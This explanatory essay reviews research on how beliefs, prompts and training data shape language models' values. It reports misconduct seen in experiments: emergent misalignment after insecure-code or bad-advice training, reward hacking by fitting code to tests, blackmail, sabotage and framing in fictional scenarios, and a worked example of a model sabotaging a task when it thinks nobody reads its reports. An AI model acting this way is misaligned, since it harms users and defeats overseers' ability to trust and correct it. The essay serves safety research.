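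None of the questions about animals is about whether animals matter. A model that comes to believe that cows have richer minds may treat them better because it already cared about minds. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment that would help to settle this, in which models had to give a life-saving medicine to either a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models favoured the chimpanzee when it had the greater mental capacity. Researchers could give the same dilemma to an altered and an unaltered copy of a model, and state exactly what each patient could think and feel. If both copies accepted these facts and chose alike, the alteration would have changed only the model's beliefs. If both accepted them but the altered copy still favoured the chimpanzee more often, its values would have changed as well.

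### The worldviews that models start with

Lopez-Sola and colleagues studied broader beliefs by giving eight models from six companies an 18-item version of the primal-beliefs questionnaire. They asked each question in a fresh conversation, repeated the survey ten times, and compared the answers with those of 5,171 adults, most of them American.

On average, the models rated the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than people did, with the largest gap on "alive". Claude Opus 5, however, scored close to the human average on the other three scales. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so the models weren't just repeating memorised answers to the published wording.

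The second survey had 42 questions about human nature, truth, morality, society and the cosmos, with 119 possible positions. All eight models gave the same verdict every time on 53 of these positions. For instance, all of their answers favored cooperation over competition and described political systems as unjust and life as worthwhile. Only the answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put a community's interests before an individual's.

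Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B to find out where the bleaker view of the world came from. The pre-trained model's scores for "good", "safe" and "alive" fell within the human range, while the post-trained model's scores were significantly lower. They suggest that training a model to anticipate harm may lead it to represent the world as more dangerous.

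This is plausible, but a model that answered at random would average 2.5 on the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale. If the human range means within one standard deviation of the average, 2.5 falls inside it for "safe" and "alive" and only slightly below it for "good". The pre-trained model's answers also varied more than the post-trained model's. Its human-like scores may therefore reflect noisy answers as much as a more positive outlook.

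The comparison also can't show whether the gloomier beliefs changed any values. Post-training made Llama answer harmful requests more safely, but it trained that behaviour directly, so the change in beliefs may not have caused it. To investigate this, developers would need to save copies of a model at several stages of post-training and test both its beliefs and its values at each stage. Even then, the order in which they changed would suggest, but not prove, that one caused the other.

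### A prompt that changed both beliefs and conduct

Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tried to change these worldviews with system prompts. Four of the prompts were single sentences telling the model that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. These barely moved the models' primal beliefs but had more effect on the second survey, especially the prompt about tax evasion.

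Both tax prompts moved models towards the view that human interests should come first and that nature has only instrumental value. The models' stated values changed while their beliefs about what the world is like barely did. Taken at face value, these answers would count against the claim that values depend on such beliefs. But a model told that it is a tax accountant may just be predicting what a tax accountant would say. Researchers could check by letting the model make a real decision for the user, such as where to build a road, and seeing whether the prompt made it give woodland less weight.

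A fifth prompt, 171 words long, was meant to convey a worldview instead of a role. It combined mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (the idea that self and world are not ultimately separate) and boundless care. It raised models' belief that the world is safe (effect size 0.58) and alive (0.63), both usually considered medium effects. It also shifted more than half of the positions in the second survey. Models became less likely to say that people are innately inclined towards evil, or that achievement gives life its purpose.

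To see whether behavior changed too, the researchers gave the models 300 harmful requests, such as how to spread a disease at a community event. Without a system prompt, two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always answered safely, while the other five models did so 36% to 72% of the time. The contemplative prompt sharply increased the share of safe answers without making models much more likely to refuse 250 harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

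Lopez-Sola and colleagues see this as a promising sign that changing a model's worldview could make it safer, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. There are several reasons to doubt that the new beliefs caused the safer behavior.

The prompt contained a value, boundless care, as well as beliefs. A model told to have boundless care might refuse to help someone spread a disease whatever it believed about non-duality. The researchers, who had proposed this prompt in earlier work, did not test the value and the beliefs separately.

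The prompt about tax evasion also sharply increased the share of safe answers, largely by making models refuse more requests of every kind, but it made them see the world as *less* safe. So the share of safe answers rose whether models came to see the world as more safe or less safe.

A more trusting view of the world should, if anything, make a model with fixed values less cautious. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to helping an honest person, −10 to helping a malicious one, and 0 to refusing. If *p* is the probability that the person asking is malicious, helping has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. At a *p* of 0.2 this is −1.2, so the model refuses. If it comes to trust people more and lowers *p* to 0.05, the expected utility rises to 0.45 and it helps. For openly malicious requests, *p* would be near 1 whatever the model believed about people in general, so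 that belief would hardly matter.

The researchers also checked which changes in worldview correlated with changes in safety. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was with the view that moral standards are relative to culture. But this was the strongest of 39 correlations, and about two of 39 unrelated positions would pass the usual significance test by chance. Models that moved towards this view also refused more harmless requests.

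A better experiment would use four prompts of the same length. One would contain only the claims about reality, another only the instruction to care, a third both, and the last neither. If the claims about reality made models safer without any mention of care, a belief would explain some of the effect. To test whether values had changed too, the researchers could tell the model how likely each person was to misuse the answer. A model whose values hadn't changed would keep the same threshold for helping, while one that cared more about the victims would refuse at a lower probability of misuse.

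### Conversations between copies of a model

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also let two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages with no task. Six of the models then answered the surveys with one of these conversations still in their context. Their scores rose on all four primal beliefs, and on the second survey the models moved towards moral relativism and the view that nature is conscious.

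Some of these conversations ended in what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, in which the two copies thank each other, use abstract spiritual language and eventually lapse into little more than symbols or silence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B usually reached it within the first half of the conversation.

Conversation also made models answer harmful requests more safely where they had room to improve, and they improved more after conversations that ended in bliss. However, those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, so the larger gains may reflect which models were talking. A conversation about arithmetic also reduced DeepSeek's harmful answers, so any long, orderly exchange might help, perhaps by making an abrupt request for something dangerous stand out. Grok 4.3 also became about six times as likely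 to refuse harmless requests.

It is especially hard to tell here whether a value changed, because the conversation contains the model's own earlier words. A model that has just written thirty messages about compassion may continue in the same style without caring about anything new. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of the model a bliss conversation written by a different model, and another copy a conversation in the same serene style in which the speakers argue for indifference to others. If both copies became equally safe, style would be a better explanation than a change in values.

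### Peer pressure and the order of the chain

If beliefs shape values, and values shape attitudes and intentions, then pressure on a model's beliefs should eventually change the rest. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models separate questions about each part of a similar scheme. Their scheme follows a tradition in psychology by putting values before beliefs, and it adds opinions, meaning stated views on particular issues.

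Researchers told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had answered yes or no to a question about green energy and that some share of its ten peers had given the opposite answer, then asked for its final answer. As the share of dissenting peers rose, the model at first kept its assigned answer and then switched quite suddenly. The table gives the share of dissenting peers at which it switched half the time.

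| Question about | From yes to no | From no to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |

When the model started from yes, it switched most easily on attitudes and least easily on values. When it started from no, it switched least easily on attitudes, and almost as easily on values as on opinions. Beliefs were not the easiest to change in either direction. GPT-4o-mini switched under much less pressure, at about 40% to 50% disagreement, but its resistance also depended on the direction of the switch.

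The table ranks how hard it is to change the model's answers to each type of question. It doesn't show which layer changes first, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked each question separately and never changed the model's belief to see whether its values changed too. They say they don't assume any causal relation between the layers.

The wording of the questions may also explain much of the ranking. Two of the three attitude questions asked whether the model felt positive about green energy *because* it was morally right or financially beneficial. Someone can like green energy and still answer no to both. Moving the model from no to yes took 95% disagreement on each of these, but 72% on the third, which asked whether it felt positively about the benefits for the nation. The intention questions also required more disagreement when they specified a motive (93% and 85%) than when they didn't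 (75%).

The questions about values also concerned green energy, so by the definitions used in social psychology they measured something closer to attitudes. A model that answers yes when asked whether it values the economic aspects of green energy may ultimately care only about people having enough money. If its peers convince it that wind farms are a poor investment, its answer can change to no without any change in what it ultimately cares about.

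To test whether beliefs influence values or values influence beliefs, researchers would have to change one of a model's answers and then ask for the others in the same conversation. Peers would dispute only a fact in some conversations, such as whether wind farms reduce emissions, and only a value in others, such as whether the welfare of future generations matters. If the model's concern for future generations weakened after the dispute about wind farms, a change in belief would have changed a value that doesn't depend on it. If its estimate of the emissions changed after the dispute about future generations, a change in values would have changed a belief, as happens in motivated reasoning.

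## Training values by supplying beliefs and reasons

When developers reward some answers and penalise others, the scores come with no explanation, so a model can learn any value that would have produced the same answers. Suppose a model loses points whenever it threatens to reveal someone's secret. It might come to care about the people it could hurt, or it might only learn to avoid threats in situations like the ones it trained on. Some developers therefore also try to teach a model what it is, what its situation is and why its rules exist, hoping to influence which of these lessons it learns.

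Training on statements about a model can change its behaviour, even without examples of that behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's responses, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. Answering in German is a habit and hardly a value, but researchers have found similar effects on more important behaviour.

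### How insecure code led to wider misconduct

In the original case of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

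The researchers also trained two control groups of models. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same insecure code, except that the users had asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a class on security. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that when a user asks for insecure code, the request explains the assistant's answer, so the model doesn't need to assume that the assistant is malicious.

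If they are right, what a model learns from an act depends on what the act implies about whoever does it. A more mundane explanation is that a model that sees insecure code only after requests for it may learn to write insecure code on request, without representing anyone's intentions.

The control group also showed some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and then asked ordinary questions in a format like the one used in training, with a note that the answer was for a class. The control models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. With GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. The harmless purpose had therefore kept misaligned behavior out of most conversations, but it had not entirely prevented GPT-4.1 from learning it.

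Another explanation is that any narrow training of this kind damages a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, report evidence against this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned after the same training. Since that version had little safety training to damage, such damage can't be the whole explanation.

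Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning. The reward scores contained much less information than written examples, yet the model generalised from bad advice to wider misconduct. They take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of bad conduct in general, and that the training made it more active.

### Choosing a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with what they call the persona selection model, in which post-training refines the Assistant, one of the characters a language model learns in pre-training. On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so the language model shifts towards a malicious Assistant, who would also give bad medical advice.

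We can illustrate this with Bayes' rule, although training doesn't literally apply it. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest assistant would cheat on a coding test one time in a thousand, and a malicious one half the time. A single example of cheating raises the probability of malice from 1% to 83%. If the user had asked the assistant to cheat, and an honest assistant was as likely to comply as a malicious one, the probability would stay at 1%.

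Some evidence for this comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice and looked for features, or directions in that activity, that had become stronger. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. Some of the reasoning models described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona before they answered.

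Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had behaved well. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These experiments show that the features affect the model's behavior, but not that the model first forms a belief about the Assistant and then acts on it. A feature could represent villainy, produce villainous answers, or do both, much as the model-free agent's number for the left-hand door was partly a prediction and partly a preference.

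If the persona account is right, the causal reading is true of language models, though in an odd way. The model answers by predicting what the Assistant would do, so a change in what it predicts the Assistant cares about is itself a change in the values the Assistant acts on. The angler could believe he was cruel and resolve to do better, but a model that only predicted its character would have no separate part that could make such a resolution. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers, and whether the underlying model has aims of its own.

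One result fits the account less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became somewhat misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived malign intent in these tastes. Perhaps it did, but to support that explanation, the account needs an independent way to predict how a model will interpret an act.

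### Permission to take the shortcut

If what a model learns from an act depends on what it takes the act to mean, developers could change the instructions for a flawed training task instead of fixing the task. Two groups tested this in October 2025. One, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on coding solutions that cheated by fitting the answers to the tests. When every training prompt explicitly asked for this kind of cheating, the models learned to solve coding problems without learning to cheat on ordinary requests.

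Tan and colleagues got the same kind of result with emergent misalignment. They put a short system prompt before each training example, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and removed the prompt after training. This almost completely prevented broad misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar prompt that only mentioned writing code for users had no such effect.

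The word "evil" in this prompt is a problem for the idea that a harmless purpose protects the model, because it made the act look more malicious and the prompt still worked. A defender of the persona account can reply that the prompt explains the malice, so the example is no longer evidence of how the Assistant behaves without it. That reply seems reasonable, but it changes the claim. The prompt now has to account for the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't have to be acceptable.

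Both groups offer an explanation that doesn't involve character. Training changes a model more when the model assigns the target answer a low probability. If the prompt already makes the model likely to cheat, training on an example of cheating does little to change its general behaviour. As this explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which produced more cheating before training generally gave better protection. However, the correlation was noisy, and some prompts worked on a pre-trained model even though they hadn't produced any cheating before training.

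In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with a prompt stating that it was Bob. The model learned to use capitals but was much less inclined to speak Spanish, so what it had learned earlier about Bob changed what it learned from the new examples. The corresponding prompt about Alice had a weaker effect, and it is unclear why. Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model by implanting a favourable belief about hacking, but this failed, which also suggests that a general belief works less reliably than an instruction attached to every example.

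*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting may arise because the training prompt differs from the test prompt, so the model shows less of its trained behaviour in general. Varying the wording of the training prompt across examples reduced this effect but also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues found that much of a trained behaviour can remain after inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Of the ten models trained with an inoculating prompt about adopting unexpected characters in role play, seven did this at most 1% of the time when they had no system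 prompt. But when the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. The models often claimed to be Hitler even when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character. Broader misalignment fell less sharply with inoculation, from 11% to 6%, and rose to 13% when the original prompt was restored.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that such prompts substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. This matters because the models learned from their own attempts, which is closer to how companies train their products. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* notes that the models still became somewhat misaligned and exploited loopholes afterwards. When Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 under the original prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6%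 of the time after learning from its own answers, compared with 21.6% after learning from another model's.

### Reading about good and bad machines

Permission changes what one set of examples implies. Developers could instead change what a model expects of AI systems before it sees those examples. Stories and articles about AI often describe machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might expect the same behavior from itself.

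Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

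The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. They had written documents to match one set of questions and held back another set. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
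|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on questions the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect limited to the questions they covered. Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model trained without such text has no example of how an AI should respond to temptation.

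All four models then received the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one given good examples 9% of the time, so the gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25. The model given bad examples, which had behaved worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training, now behaved better, possibly because it is easier to train a model out of conduct it represents clearly.

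A model without post-training may choose the good action only because it predicts that an AI would, so the table could reflect the models' beliefs about AIs more than their values. The results after post-training are better evidence about values, but the models still only picked between two written options. The documents also explained why each AI had rejected the alternative, so we can't tell whether the examples or the reasons produced the effect. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because every run was expensive.

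The good examples also gave no protection against emergent misalignment, which suggests that a favourable starting point doesn't stop later evidence from changing the model. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes the more specific remedy of adding stories about AI systems that exploit flawed tests in training but are otherwise good. In the earlier example, suppose pre-training gave a probability of 10% to a character like this that cheats half the time, leaving 89% for the honest assistant. One example of cheating would then raise the probability of malice to only 9%, because this character would be a better explanation for the cheating.

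### Giving the reasons for the rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its models to have. The document states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The earlier version concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). The new one explains the thinking behind them, in the hope that Claude will handle cases that no rule covers.

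The best evidence that explanations help comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe fictional situations in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant refrained lowered the rate only to 15%.

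The researchers then generated new answers to such situations with temporary instructions that encouraged honesty, openness and respect for human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant again resisted but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations worked at least as well. In these, a *user* faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on the constitution. Training on them cut the model's own rate of misconduct to about 1%, even though the assistant never faced the dilemma itself in these conversations. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the last step in preparing the conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

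The reasons could plausibly explain these differences, but the answers differed in other ways too. An assistant instructed to respect human decisions may sound calmer, consider more options or propose better ones. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could keep the decision and tone of each answer the same, and replace the relevant reasons in half the answers with irrelevant remarks of equal length.

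In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values after pre-training, and then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models came to have different values depending on how the documents had explained that behaviour. Suppose two models learn from the same conversations to advise against boiling lobsters alive. The first was trained on documents that explained this advice by saying that lobsters can suffer, and the second on documents that said diners find the practice upsetting. If asked about a painful method of slaughter that no diner will see, only the first model should object.

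This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different examples, because only the explanation varied. But a factual explanation such as "lobsters can suffer" supports the advice only for a model that already objects to suffering, or that learns from the document that it should. Much of what researchers call a reason in these experiments is a more general value, such as a commitment to honesty. The results therefore support teaching a model general values and how to apply them more than they support the idea that facts alone would give it those values.

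### Reciting a reason and using it

A model might learn to quote its constitution in the right places without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues examined this risk in another experiment by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI. A large, well-made set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that remembered more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about their values and were less likely to blackmail anyone.

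The correlation is encouraging, but the models had read different amounts of material, and more reading could improve both memory and conduct without one causing the other. The models also answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *they* think. This was still true of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. In one of the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

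These findings partly support the worry in *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* that such training may improve a character but leave other parts of the model unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues reply that the improvements survived further reinforcement learning and combined well with it. That is a good sign that the improvements last, though the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior. Training that rewarded bad behavior would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in that case.

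Another reply is to train the use of principles directly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so a model can't succeed by memorising one of them. The aim is to train a model to reason from a constitution it has never seen. Such a model would use its reasons, but its more specific values would depend on whoever wrote the latest constitution.

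### Values that depend on a belief

A value that a model holds for a reason can weaken when the reason does. Suppose developers teach a model to report its objections to a task instead of quietly sabotaging it, on the grounds that someone reads every report. To the model, sabotage is worth 4. Reporting is worth 10 if someone acts on the report and 0 otherwise, minus 1 for the effort in either case. If the model thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will act on the report, reporting is worth 8, so the model reports. If it learns that the chance is only 20%, reporting is worth 1, so the model has a reason to sabotage the task.

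A developer could reply that we should sometimes want a model's values to depend on its beliefs in this way. If a rule exists only because of a mistake, a model that understands the reason for the rule can help correct it, while one that learned only the rule will follow it regardless. Where breaking a rule would be too dangerous, developers can give the model several independent reasons for it, or make the rule depend less on the model's beliefs by training the model to follow it even when an argument against it seems convincing.

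False reasons are a worse basis for values. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models gave up implausible beliefs under scrutiny, and a capable model may check what its developers told it. If it finds that nobody has read the reports, it has grounds to doubt everything else they taught it, including things that are true. Deceiving a model may also wrong it, if it can be wronged, and even if it can't, there is reason to hesitate before using a lie to teach honesty.

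Most of the methods above can be used without deceiving the model. Kutasov and colleagues made their stories clearly fictional, whereas some of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents were written as news articles and research papers about events that never happened. Telling a model that it may exploit a loophole is honest if the developers allow this during training, unlike telling a helpful model that it is evil.

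Statements about the model's own character are harder to judge. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents stating that Anthropic wants Claude to have some trait, and others stating that Claude already tends to have it. A statement about what Anthropic wants is true whether or not the training works, but a statement that Claude already tends to have the trait may be false when the model reads it and become true as a result. A developer who isn't comfortable with that can use only documents about what it wants, and could test whether they work less well by training one copy of a model on each kind.
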